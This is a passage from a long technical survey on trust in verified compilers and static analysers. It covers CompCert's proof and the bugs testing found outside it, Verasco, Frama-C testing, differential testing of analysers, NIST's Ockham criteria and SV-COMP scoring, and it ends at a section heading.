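Rideau and Leroy also had to assume that the source program is safe. They give a C function that sets y only if x is not zero, and later reads y only if x is not zero. The checker doesn't track that the two tests always agree, so it requires y to match its register at the start of the function, when y has no value yet. Rejecting the function would be a false alarm, so the checker ignores this kind of requirement for variables that aren't parameters. It can do so because a safe program never uses a variable before giving it a value.

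The new checker was about 350 lines long and needed 900 lines of proof. The old register allocation and spilling passes needed 4,300, even though they already relied on a checker for the colouring. Proving the colouring heuristic as well would have brought that total above 10,000. The new check added 6% to compilation time. On CompCert's test suite, it raised no false alarms and found several mistakes in the allocator it was checking.

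### Verified, validated and certifying compilers

Leroy distinguishes three ways to gain trust in compiled code. Let Comp(S) be the result of compiling S, which is either OK(C), meaning that the compiler has produced the program C, or Error. Let S ≈ C mean that C preserves the semantics of S. A compiler is verified if it comes with a formal proof that

for all S and C, Comp(S) = OK(C) ⇒ S ≈ C.

The second way leaves the compiler unverified and adds a validator, a program that compares S with C after each compilation. An unverified validator is helpful, but it may have bugs of its own. A verified validator comes with a proof that

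for all S and C, Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C.

This gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. To see why, treat the compiler and the validator as a single new compiler, Comp′:

```
Comp'(S):
    if Comp(S) = OK(C) and Validate(S, C) = true
        return OK(C)
    else
        return Error
```

Comp′ returns OK(C) only if the validator has accepted S and C, and the validator's theorem then gives S ≈ C. So Comp′ meets the definition of a verified compiler. The proof requires no assumptions about Comp, which could be full of bugs. This approach makes sense when checking an answer is much simpler than finding one, as with graph colouring.

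The third way is a certifying compiler, which supplies a certificate with the compiled program. The certificate is a proof that the program has some property, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. Similarly, type annotations in compiled Java code serve as a certificate, which a type checker verifies. Neural network verifiers that supply a proof with each verdict also follow this approach. A certificate covers only the property it states, so a program that prints 11 instead of 7 could still carry a valid certificate of memory safety.

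| Approach | What the developers prove | What happens at each compilation | If the compiler has a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | The compiler preserves semantics | No further check | The proof rules out miscompilation |
| Verified validator | The validator accepts only correct translations | The validator compares S with C | A wrong translation causes an error |
| Certifying compiler | Ideally, the certificate checker accepts only valid proofs | The compiler supplies a proof about C | The recipient rejects an invalid proof |

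A verified compiler can still be useless. A compiler that reports an error for every program never produces wrong code, so it counts as verified, just as Meyer's tool that rejects every program counts as sound. Leroy treats a compiler's success on real programs as a matter of quality, which testing must establish.

Unlike a validator, a direct proof can also show that a pass never fails. A validator may reject a correct translation, and some such rejections are unavoidable in general because no program can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. Blazy mentions that validation also adds compilation time. These drawbacks seem minor for critical software, since an unnecessary compilation error delays the developers but doesn't put a faulty program on an aircraft.

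### Cost and speed

In 2009, CompCert and its proof came to 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years of work. The proof of correctness made up 76% of the lines, more than five times the 14% for the compiler's algorithms. The formal semantics of the languages made up the other 10%. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years. AbsInt's overview, based on a 2018 paper, gives 100,000 lines and six person-years.

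Changing the compiler means changing the proof too, but an early experiment required only modest changes. Leroy adapted the back end, the part that generates assembly code, from the PowerPC to the ARM processor in about three weeks, altering less than 15% of the development.

Leroy also compared the speed of code compiled by CompCert and by gcc 4.0.1. On average, CompCert's code was 7% slower than gcc's at the first optimisation level (-O1) and 12% slower at the second (-O2). It was more than twice as fast as gcc's unoptimised code. The standard test programs used features of C that CompCert didn't support, so Leroy had to assemble his own set, which he warned was too small for firm conclusions.

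The current manual reports similar results against the newer GCC 11 on a 64-bit ARM processor. CompCert's code is about 10% slower than GCC's at -O1 and about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. The comparison with -O1 somewhat favours CompCert, since GCC has higher optimisation levels. In older figures on CompCert's website, which use GCC 4, the gap grew from 10% at -O1 to 20% at -O3. CompCert still performs no loop optimisations, which Blazy describes as particularly hard to prove correct, and it falls further behind on programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic.

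However, makers of critical software who had been compiling without optimisation can get faster programs by switching to CompCert. Blazy says the avionics and nuclear industries used it mainly for this reason and for the evidence it could supply to certification authorities. In March 2026, CompCert was qualified for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. According to its release history, this was the first time developers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler towards certification.

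## Where could CompCert still go wrong, and what did testing find?

CompCert's theorem covers only part of the path from a C file to a running program, and it depends on handwritten definitions. The proof can't reveal mistakes in those definitions or in the parts it leaves out, so researchers have also tested CompCert as they would any other compiler.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing eleven C compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs.

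### Comparing compilers on random programs

Every program that Csmith generates ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables. The testers don't need to know the correct checksum in advance, because they compile the program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If one compiler's version prints a different checksum from the rest, that compiler is probably at fault.

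The method works only if each program has exactly one meaning. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. If a test program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could print different checksums. Csmith therefore analyses each program while generating it. For example, it replaces the call in p + func() if func might change p, because the result could depend on the order of evaluation. It also adds run-time checks, such as tests for null pointers.

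Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255 when comparing a signed 8-bit number with an unsigned one. Eleven of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with the optimiser switched off.

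CompCert also produced wrong code at first. Version 1.6 for the PowerPC miscompiled this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression 1 && x is either 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, but the code CompCert generated returned 0. CompCert used an unsigned comparison instead of a signed one, which treated −1 as 4,294,967,295, a number larger than both 0 and 1. This bug and five similar ones were in front-end code that the proof did not yet cover. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to C's implicit conversions between integer types.

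Two further bugs affected functions that need a lot of stack memory. The PowerPC instruction that reserves this memory has a 16-bit field for the offset, so the offset can't go below −32,768. CompCert generated an offset of −44,432. Its formal semantics of the PowerPC left out the limit, so the proof didn't rule out such an instruction. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

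By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler Yang and colleagues had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. They had searched it for about six CPU-years.

### How much can random testing show?

Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that does most of the optimising, though it found bugs there in all the other compilers. This is good evidence that the proof prevents the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

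Testing with Csmith doesn't show that CompCert is free of errors. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, repeats Dijkstra's point that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none. At best, a long run without failures gives a statistical bound on the failure rate. If CompCert miscompiled three in every million of Csmith's programs, a run of a million would still find nothing about 5% of the time. The bound also applies only to programs like Csmith's, which in 2011 had no floating-point numbers, strings, dynamic memory allocation, unions, recursion or function pointers. Donaldson also notes that how many bugs a tool finds depends partly on how much earlier testing has hardened the program. Repeating the same kind of test on the same code therefore adds less and less.

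CompCert's code did change, however. By 2013 it had a new register allocator, 64-bit integers and function inlining, which replaces a call with a copy of the function's body. John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, the second time with a lot of inlining, and found no wrong code. Leroy replied that Csmith had still been a great help, because it had found missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error, which the theorem allows.

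GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, did almost as well in these runs, with GCC miscompiling one program and Clang none. But Regehr had switched off their optimisers, and he expected each to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisation on. CompCert's advantage was that it made no detectable errors while producing faster code than GCC and Clang did without optimisation.

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, by Le, Afshari and Su, introduced another way to test compilers. The tester runs an existing program on some input, then alters code that the run never reached. The altered program must still give the same output on that input, so any difference points to a compiler bug. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), intensive testing with Csmith and with this method had found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert.

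### The trusted computing base

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked for every place where an error could still lead CompCert to generate wrong code. The proof covers the middle of this path:

```
C source file
   |   preprocessing, parsing        partly proved
   v
syntax tree
   |   translation, optimisation     proved
   v
assembly code as a data structure
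   |   expansion, printing           not proved
   v
assembly code as text
   |   assembler, linker             outside CompCert
   v
executable file
```

Even in the proved part, users have to trust Coq. Its kernel, the component that checks every finished proof, might accept an invalid one. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that Coq has had about one critical bug a year. One of these bugs let users prove a falsehood by defining a type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé still consider the danger to CompCert slight, because a developer would have to trigger such a bug by accident, fail to notice, and thereby "prove" a faulty optimisation that fails too rarely for tests to catch.

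To produce a runnable CompCert, Coq's extractor removes the proofs and translates the remaining code into the programming language OCaml, which the OCaml compiler then turns into a program. An error in either tool could make CompCert miscompile despite the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extractor bug that could do this, but they note that CompCert is perhaps the only major project that uses the extractor, so the extractor gets little testing elsewhere.

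The proof also uses axioms, which are statements that Coq accepts without proof. Some are general principles of logic that mathematicians have shown to be consistent with Coq's own logic. Others connect Coq to functions written by hand in OCaml, such as the register allocator. A Coq function always returns the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function might count its calls and return 1 the first time and 2 the second. It would then be possible to prove in Coq that two calls give equal results, even though the results differ when the program runs. CompCert's allocator keeps a few global variables between calls. This would cause harm only if CompCert ran the allocator twice on the same input and went wrong when the results differed, which Monniaux and Boulmé think is unlikely but not obviously impossible.

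At the start of the path, much of the work of turning a text file into a syntax tree has no proof. It was here that CompCert misread programs like this one:

```
char a[] = {7, 8};
int main(void) {
    char a[] = {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, b[sizeof(a)];
    return sizeof(b);
}
```

In C, the `a` in `sizeof(a)` refers to the array declared just before it on the same line, so the program should return 5. CompCert used the size of the outer array, which would give 2. The proved passes then correctly translated a syntax tree that already contained this error.

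CompCert's formal semantics of C could also differ from what programmers or other verification tools take C to mean. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating system kernel seL4, preferred to check the output of gcc because he could not be certain that CompCert made the same assumptions about C as the seL4 team's proofs.

### Bugs after the end of the proof

The proved passes produce assembly code as a data structure that gives each instruction a name and a list of registers. Unproved OCaml code then turns this structure into text, with a separate print statement for each kind of instruction.

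One of these statements printed the registers in the wrong order for some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c and round only at the end. Suppose a program should compute 2 × 3 + 4 and the printer swaps the last two registers. The data structure is correct, as the theorem guarantees, but the printed text makes the processor compute 2 × 4 + 3, which is 11 instead of 10. The assembler accepts the text because it is a valid instruction.

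The bug went unnoticed because CompCert uses these instructions only when a programmer explicitly asks for them, which is rare. The 2011 version of Csmith could not have found it, since it generated no floating-point code. Random programs did expose a similar bug in CompCert-KVX, a version of the compiler for another processor. That version printed "nand" instructions as "and".

The other bug was in copying blocks of memory, which CompCert does whenever a program copies a structure. The proved passes treat the copy as a single pseudo-instruction, and unproved code expands it into real instructions. The expansion needs a few working registers, and these may overlap with the registers that hold the two addresses. As a simplified example, suppose the expansion wants the source address in R5 and the destination address in R6, but they start out the other way round:

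```
R5 = R6;    // move the source address
R6 = R5;    // move the destination address
```

The first line overwrites the destination address, so both registers end up with the source address. The program then copies the block onto itself and leaves the destination unchanged. To avoid this, the expansion code must test for overlaps and choose its registers accordingly. CompCert's test was incorrect on four architectures: PowerPC, RISC-V, 32-bit ARM and 64-bit ARM. Programs compiled, assembled and linked without error, but the executable was wrong. Regehr's comparison used x86, so it could not have revealed a bug limited to these four.

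A third group of errors was in CompCert's assembly semantics, which lists the registers each pseudo-instruction may overwrite, or "clobber". The proof relies on these lists, but Monniaux and Boulmé found that some registers were missing from them on both kinds of ARM and on RISC-V. The omissions had not yet produced any wrong code because CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers.

But a correct-looking improvement to the compiler could have changed that. When a program calls a function, the processor stores the address to return to in a register. A function that calls others must save this address in memory, because each call replaces it. Many compilers gain speed by leaving out the saving and restoring in functions that make no calls. In CompCert for RISC-V, some pseudo-instructions used the return-address register as working space, although the semantics did not list it as overwritten.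 If somebody had added the optimisation, a function that made no calls but contained one of these pseudo-instructions would have overwritten its own return address and jumped to the wrong place when it finished. The proof of the optimisation would still have succeeded, because in the semantics the register kept its value. As with the analyser that ignored the wrap-around of u + 1, the reasoning is sound for a semantics that misdescribes the machine.

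Monniaux and Boulmé proposed moving the choice between cases into proved code and leaving only simple, fixed expansions unproved. Kreckel and Bérard (2026), in *Certified Translation in TXS Core*, did something similar for memory copies at Framatome, mainly to make programs faster. Framatome's generated C code contains thousands of consecutive small assignments, which CompCert compiled to machine code about twice as large and slow as GCC's. Working in Chamois, an extended version of CompCert, Kreckel and Bérard merged neighbouring copies into larger blocks, then split these into pieces that each correspond to one machine instruction. They proved both steps correct, which removed the need for the complicated unproved expansion. On code for a reactor protection system, the affected sections became 1.9 times smaller and faster on average.

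### The assembler, the processor and code from other compilers

CompCert relies on an ordinary assembler and linker to produce the executable. AbsInt sells a tool called Valex that disassembles the executable and compares it with CompCert's internal assembly code. Since Valex doesn't start from the printed text, it should also catch printing errors like the one in the fused multiply-add.

The executable must also work with the operating system and with code from other compilers. For example, when a 64-bit register holds a 32-bit number, some platforms require the unused half to be zero, some require it to repeat the sign bit, and others allow any value. If CompCert's code relies on zeros and another compiler's code calls it with arbitrary bits there, the result may be wrong. CompCert's semantics doesn't describe registers at this level, so its developers have to keep the conventions consistent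 by hand. The semantics also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In theory, a proved optimisation could therefore delete the programmer's check for failure, although Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did.

None of the bugs reviewed was in the proved parts of CompCert. Two were in the rules for building the syntax tree, a few were in the semantics of particular processors, and most were in the final expansion and printing. The reviewers found none caused by the extractor or the axioms, even though academic researchers have put much effort into eliminating both. They argue that systematically testing every instruction and checking CompCert's model of the processor against real hardware would do more good.

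The developers have also extended the proof. According to CompCert's release history, they added a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and, in 2021, verified handling of bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word. In 2023 they were still fixing minor issues in the unverified front end.

### Certification and the tests that remain

The German company MTU makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, describe how MTU qualified the compiler for the engines' control software under the nuclear standard IEC 60880. They include staff of MTU and AbsInt as well as CompCert's developers, so theirs is not an outside assessment. MTU used the proof as one part of a longer argument:

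| Step | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | gcc | Test suite, with coding rules that allow only basic features |
| Parsing | CompCert | Public test suite for the unproved parts |
| Compilation | CompCert | Formal proof |
| Assembling and linking | gcc | Valex, test suite and record of past use |
| Source code free of undefined behaviour | Astrée | Sound static analysis |

MTU then tested the control unit in a simulator, which it requires before any test on a real engine. CompCert passed all the functional tests. It also reduced the estimated worst-case processor load by about 28% compared with the old compiler without optimisation.

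Verified compilers are tested partly because safety standards require it. When AbsInt (2018) added a commercial test suite to CompCert's qualification kit, the company's chief executive, Christian Ferdinand, hoped that the suite would give confidence in the formal semantics of C, which the proof assumes. He did not expect it to find bugs in the verified code. Kreckel and Bérard likewise say that a proved translation can't replace thorough validation of the final control system. They think such a translation is useful mainly because it justifies relying on simulations and proofs about the engineers' original diagrams.

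Civil aviation took longer to accept CompCert's proof as evidence. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues evaluated CompCert in 2011 for flight-control software at level A, the most critical category, but its qualification for the ATR aircraft came only in 2026. AdaCore explains that aviation guidance sets the strictest requirements for tools that can insert errors into level A software, as compilers can, and the lightest for tools that can only fail to detect errors.

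The ATR qualification lets the manufacturer use CompCert as evidence that properties of the source code also hold for the machine code, even with optimisation. According to AbsInt's announcement in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), formal verification of the source code can now replace certain tests of whether the machine code meets its detailed requirements and copes with abnormal conditions.

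## How can a static analyser's own soundness be checked?

Astrée's designers proved their abstract domains sound on paper, but the analyser that Airbus runs is a large handwritten program. According to the thesis *Verasco*, a soundness bug in an analyser's code would nullify the analyser's guarantees. Such bugs are also hard to notice, because when the analyser misses an error, its output is the same as if the error did not exist.

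### Proving the analyser's code correct

*A formally-verified C static analyzer* (Jourdan et al., 2015) describes Verasco, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, and its soundness proof in the Coq proof assistant. Verasco accepts most of the 1999 version of C, including floating-point arithmetic, but not recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

The theorem is about any program S that Verasco accepts:

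Verasco raises no alarm on S ⇒ S is safe.

As in CompCert's theorem, "safe" means that no behaviour of S goes wrong. The theorem assumes that S is safe, and Verasco proves this if it raises no alarm on S. The program that CompCert compiles from S then has no runtime error either.

Verasco and CompCert also share a formal semantics, so their rules for C can't differ. If that semantics misdescribed some feature of C, a program accepted by Verasco might not do what the programmer meant once compiled, but it would still not go wrong, because the two theorems together link Verasco's result to the assembly code. This assumes that CompCert's description of the processor and the unproved steps after compilation are correct.

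Verasco combines relational domains such as octagons, which link several variables, with non-relational domains such as intervals, which describe each variable separately. Its modular design lets developers add more domains, but each one needs its own machine-checked proof before the soundness theorem covers it. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of false alarms. Astrée's developers removed false alarms by repeatedly rewriting rules and inventing domains, and doing the same in a proved analyser would mean updating the proof each time.

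In *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, Cuoq, Monate and colleagues doubted, three years before Verasco, that industry would move en masse to a verified analyser bundled with a verified compiler. They thought that even the most enlightened companies preferred to replace one step of their process at a time. Such a company needs some assurance that its new analyser agrees with its existing compiler, and they suggested getting it by random testing.

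### Testing Frama-C against real executions

Frama-C is an open-source platform for analysing C programs. Its value analysis over-approximates the values each variable can take at each point in the program. The Frama-C team tested it with Csmith, a random program generator that had found many compiler bugs.

Testers can't check analysers simply by comparing their outputs, as they do with compilers, because sound analysers can produce different results. For the same variable, one may compute [1, 6] and another [−5, 6], and both may be sound. Cuoq and colleagues therefore needed other ways to recognise a wrong answer.

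They first turned the value analysis into an interpreter. They had Csmith generate programs without inputs, so that every variable had exactly one value at any moment. They then changed the analysis so that it never merged execution paths or replaced an exact value with a range. The analyser could then compute each program's checksum, which they compared with the one printed by the compiled program.

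They also tested the analyser in its normal mode. For each program, the analyser output everything it had inferred about the variables' final values as a C assertion, such as `x >= 3 && x <= 7`. The testers added the assertion to the end of the program, then compiled and ran the program. If the assertion failed, a real execution had produced a value that the analyser had ruled out, so the analysis was unsound.

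Each mode can find bugs that the other misses. If x is 5 but a bug makes the interpreter compute 6, the checksum will probably be wrong. In normal mode, the same bug might turn the interval [3, 7] into [4, 8], which still contains 5, so the assertion would hold. But the interpreter never raises an alarm on a correct program, so only normal mode revealed bugs in the code that issues alarms.

The team found and fixed fifty bugs in Frama-C, which companies were already using. One was in the code that breaks complicated statements into simple ones. As a simplified example, take

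```
x = s.f = 9;
```

where f is an unsigned field of three bits, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 7. C stores 1 in the field, because the higher bits don't fit, and then gives x that stored value. Frama-C rewrote such statements like this:

```
tmp = 9;
s.f = tmp;
x = tmp;
```

Now x is 9. If the program then divided by x − 1, the analyser would calculate a divisor of 8 and miss a division by zero.

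Most of the bugs were obscure, and some could appear only in programs that industrial coding rules forbid. Twenty-two of the bug reports concerned Frama-C's slicer, which removes code that doesn't affect a chosen result. After the repairs, several CPU-months of testing found no new bugs in a release of Frama-C.

Frama-C also found bugs in Csmith, which is supposed to generate only programs without undefined behaviour. One generated program added 1 to an unsigned 31-bit field that already held its largest value. C converts such a field to a signed 32-bit integer before adding, so the addition overflows. Compilers had accepted programs like this without reporting a problem.

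These tests compare the analyser with what GCC and Clang do, including where the C standard leaves a choice to the compiler. A proof about a formal semantics can't check that by itself. However, each test program had only one execution, because Cuoq and colleagues switched off all inputs. With unknown inputs, the analyser's ranges would have been too wide to reveal its mistakes. The tests therefore provide weaker evidence about programs that read inputs, the kind most users want to analyse.

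### Comparing six analysers with one another

Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2019) compared analysers directly in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers*. Their tool, α-Diff, takes a correct program and inserts a single assertion that some expression never equals some constant. Each analyser then returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". α-Diff generated 25,960 variants from 1,393 programs used in SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, and ran six analysers on them.

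Nobody knows in advance which of these assertions can fail, so α-Diff uses disagreements between analysers. It flags an analyser as possibly unsound if that analyser reports "safe" and several others report "unsafe". CBMC, one of the six, provides stronger evidence because it follows loops for a limited number of rounds and tracks every bit exactly, which makes it an under-approximation. Any failure it finds is therefore real (unless CBMC itself has a bug), and any analyser that reported "safe" is wrong.

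One variant looked roughly like this:

```
int i = 0;
while (i < 100000) {
    assert(i != 13);
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The assertion fails on the fourteenth pass, but the analyser SMACK, which had won second place in the 2017 competition, reported that the program was safe. SMACK's designers explained that it replaces large constants in competition programs with smaller ones to save time. It had replaced 100,000 with 10, so the loop ended before i reached 13. This replacement also caused a false alarm when α-Diff instead put `assert(i != 10)` after the loop. The designers confirmed both problems but didn't fix them because they had intended this behaviour.

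Other bugs were unintentional. CPAchecker, which won the competition in 2018 and 2019, did not account for the possibility that 2x is zero when x is an unknown integer. Its code for analysing the factors of a product was wrong when the product was zero, and its developers fixed the bug within hours.

The analysers Crab, SeaHorn and SMACK had a subtler problem, because they analyse the intermediate code that the LLVM compiler produces from the C source, not the source itself. If a program reads a variable it never initialised, the compiler may assume the value is 0 and simplify the program accordingly. The analyser's verdict is then sound for the simplified code, but the same source may fail when compiled differently. Klinger and colleagues asked professional C developers about three programs with undefined behaviour. Of the twelve developers whose answers they kept, ten considered such programs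 unsafe.

In all, they found ten undocumented problems in four of the six analysers. Six concerned soundness and four concerned precision. The designers confirmed every problem reported to them.

Disagreement can cast suspicion on the wrong analyser, though. In one case CPAchecker reported "safe" and three others reported "unsafe", but CPAchecker was right and the others were imprecise. When the researchers checked the reports by hand, they found no such false alarms among cases where at least four analysers had disagreed with the suspected one. Comparing the six can't reveal a mistake they all share, and analysers that rely on the same compiler are likely to share some.

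### The Ockham criteria

Both kinds of testing look for bugs in an analyser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead set a public pass mark. Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, list three rules:

1. The tool's makers claim that it is sound.
2. For at least one class of error and one test case, the tool produces findings for at least 75% of the places where such an error could occur.
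3. Even one incorrect finding disqualifies the tool.

A finding is a definite statement that a place in the code has a certain error or does not. Analysers like Astrée only warn of possible errors, so they make a finding wherever they give no warning. If a program contains 100 divisions and the analyser warns about 20 of them, it has made 80 findings, each stating that a division is safe. A false alarm isn't a finding, so it doesn't break the third rule, but too many false alarms break the second.

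NIST evaluated Astrée and Frama-C, the latter with Eva, its newer value analysis. It used the Juliet test suite, a collection of small artificial programs. Each has a "bad" function with a deliberate error and at least one "good" function in which the error is corrected. The evaluators compiled a list of the known errors, B, and collected each tool's warnings, W. The third rule then requires

B ⊆ W,

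which means that the tool warns about every known error. Astrée did so for all 18,954 errors considered and Frama-C for all 18,826, and NIST concluded that both tools satisfied the criteria.

Reaching these perfect scores took a lot of work. The first comparison between a tool's findings and the list almost always produced thousands of mismatches, which the evaluators investigated class by class, often with the developers' help. Many were mistakes in NIST's list, and Astrée's alarms led to thousands of corrections. For example, one group of programs allocated enough memory for a pointer instead of for the two-integer structure it pointed to. Only writing the second integer went out of bounds, but the list gave the first write as the error.

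Other mismatches came from how the tools modelled library functions. Astrée at first missed 54 errors in which a program printed a string with no end marker and so read past the end of the array. The model of `printf` supplied for the evaluation did nothing, so Astrée's analysis did not include the read. After the evaluators replaced the model with a loop that read each character, Astrée raised the missing alarms.

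Black and Walia also excluded some cases from the comparison. In one group, a program copied too many bytes into an array at the start of a structure, overrunning the array but staying inside the structure. Astrée raised no alarm, and they removed these cases, noting that programmers often copy whole structures this way. They also excluded every test of `gets`, an unsafe input function, because Frama-C's library didn't describe it properly.

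The third rule is therefore less strict than it sounds. Black and Walia write that they expected the tools to pass and planned to interpret the rules liberally, and they published the exceptions they made. Many of these seem reasonable, but a user who had kept the original model of `printf` would have missed real errors. The result holds only for the models and settings that NIST finally used. AbsInt warned that its models were only examples and that users should check them.

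NIST did not test the second rule because it decided that counting all the places where an error could occur was not worth the effort. Black and Walia believed that both tools would pass because each had produced thousands of warnings. This argument is weak, since a tool that warned about every line would also produce thousands of warnings and would pass the test B ⊆ W. The evaluation is good evidence that the two analysers miss few errors of the kinds in Juliet, but it doesn't establish how precise they are.

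### Scores and witnesses at SV-COMP

SV-COMP does penalise false alarms. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report on its fifteenth edition, which evaluated 74 verification tools. The C tools faced up to 36,402 tasks, each consisting of a program, a property and the expected answer. The scoring is as follows:

| Verifier's answer | Correct | Incorrect |
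|---|---|---|
| The property holds | +2 | −32 (a wrong proof) |
| The program violates the property | +1 | −16 (a false alarm) |

A wrong proof cancels sixteen correct ones. If a verifier is right with probability p when it claims a proof, it gains points on average only if

2p − 32(1 − p) > 0,

so p must be above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for reporting a violation is the same. A verifier that is less certain does better to answer "unknown", which costs nothing.

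The best tools make few mistakes. These are the three medallists in the overall category for C:

| Verifier | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |

UAutomizer won despite three wrong proofs, any one of which would have disqualified it under NIST's third rule. In the category for concurrent programs, the newcomer iekke took third place with 22 wrong proofs and 44 false alarms. Goblint and Mopsa, which are based on abstract interpretation, each proved about 10,000 programs correct with no wrong proofs.

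In many categories, a verifier earns points for a correct answer only if it also supplies a witness, which is the competition's name for a certificate. A violation witness describes an execution that leads to the error. A correctness witness contains facts that help to prove the program correct. If the loop above had `assert(i != 10)` after it instead of the assertion inside, a useful fact would be that 0 ≤ i ≤ 100,000 whenever the program tests the loop condition. Checking the proof takes three short steps, however many times the loop runs. The fact is true at the start, and each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, i is also at least 100,000, so it must be exactly 100,000 and the assertion holds.

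Separate tools called validators check the witnesses. If a witness is required and no validator confirms it, the verifier gets no points for that answer. This happened to 2,456 correct answers by the verifier ESBMC-kind in one category, while another 7,273 earned points. In 2026 the organisers cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5 but left the verifiers' limit at 15. They wanted to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

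A confirmed witness is more useful to somebody with a particular program than the verifier's past record, because it supports the verdict on that program even if the verifier has bugs. But the user then has to trust the validator, and SV-COMP's validators are not small checkers that have been proved correct, as CompCert's are. UAutomizer and CPAchecker, for example, serve as both verifiers and validators. UAutomizer won the overall category for validating correctness witnesses. It judged 74,061 witnesses correctly and wrongly confirmed 11 bad ones. These counts are uncertain because nobody knows the right answer for most witnesses. In those cases, the organisers accept the result given by at least 75% of the validators that reached a decision, provided at least two did.

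Many proofs also go unchecked because the competition has no supported format for correctness witnesses about memory safety or data races, or for programs in its array, floating-point and heap categories. In these cases, a claim of correctness earns two points whenever it matches the expected answer.

The SV-COMP tasks are public, and during a training phase the teams see their tools' results and can fix bugs before the final run. This improves the tools, but a tool that gives few wrong answers on these tasks may give more on other programs. Klinger and colleagues tested six analysers, five of which had taken part in SV-COMP, and the competition had revealed none of the bugs they found.

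### What each method would catch

Two faults from the start of this history show how the methods differ. One analyser ignored writes through pointers, and the other treated u + 1 as ordinary arithmetic, although machine integers wrap around.

| Method | Ignored pointer writes | Wrong arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The developers can't complete the proof | The proof may succeed if the semantics has the same fault, unless it is linked to the compiler's proof |
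| Random programs compared with real executions | Found if a test program's result depends on such a write | Found if a test program's numbers wrap round |
| Comparison of analysers | Found unless the others ignore these writes too | Found unless the others make the same assumption |
| Ockham criteria | Found if a listed error depends on such a write | Found if listed, but the evaluators may excuse it as a difference in models |
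| SV-COMP | Costs 32 points for each wrong proof | The same, if a task depends on it |

Only a proof covers programs that nobody has tried, as soundness requires. A proof needs a formal semantics, though, and Beyer and Strejček describe a clear one as "painfully missing" for languages like C and Java. Random testing does not need one, because it compares the analyser with compilers already in use.

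## Should practical analysers give up soundness?

Most commercial analysers are unsound by design. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, recall that this was controversial among researchers around 2000 but became close to standard for commercial products over the next decade. They describe Coverity, which turned a research bug finder into a product in 2002. By the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code between them. Its tool aimed to find as many serious errors as possible while raising few false alarms, rather than to prove that a program had no errors.

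### Three costs

Xie and colleagues argue that a bug finder has three drawbacks: the errors it misses, the computing time it needs, and the time its users spend on it. Reducing one often increases another. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether soundness is good or bad until somebody has estimated all three for a particular use.

As a made-up example, suppose a sound analyser raises 1,000 alarms on a program, 20 of them real, and an unsound one raises 50, of which 15 are real. At 15 minutes per alarm, users need 250 hours to check the first list and 12.5 hours to check the second. The sound analyser finds five more errors, and each takes an extra 47.5 hours of checking. That time would be well spent on flight-control software, but probably not on a photo-sharing app. The calculation assumes that people read all 1,000 alarms. If they give up after 100, and the real errors are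 spread evenly through the list, they find only two.

Xie and colleagues made three predictions from this model. One was that unsound tools would come first in almost every area, because requiring soundness leaves designers fewer ways to make a tool fast and usable. Type systems had followed this pattern. C and C++, the most widely used languages of the 1980s, had deliberately unsound type systems. Java, the first popular language intended to have a sound static type system, arrived only in the mid-1990s.

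They also predicted that sound tools would eventually succeed where soundness adds almost no burden, or where a single missed error could be catastrophic. Astrée fits the second case. They expected most sound tools to ask users for some extra information about the program, because a little of it can turn an undecidable problem into one that a computer can solve in time proportional to the program's length. Astrée's users, for example, supply input ranges and a maximum running time.

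### What Coverity learned from its customers

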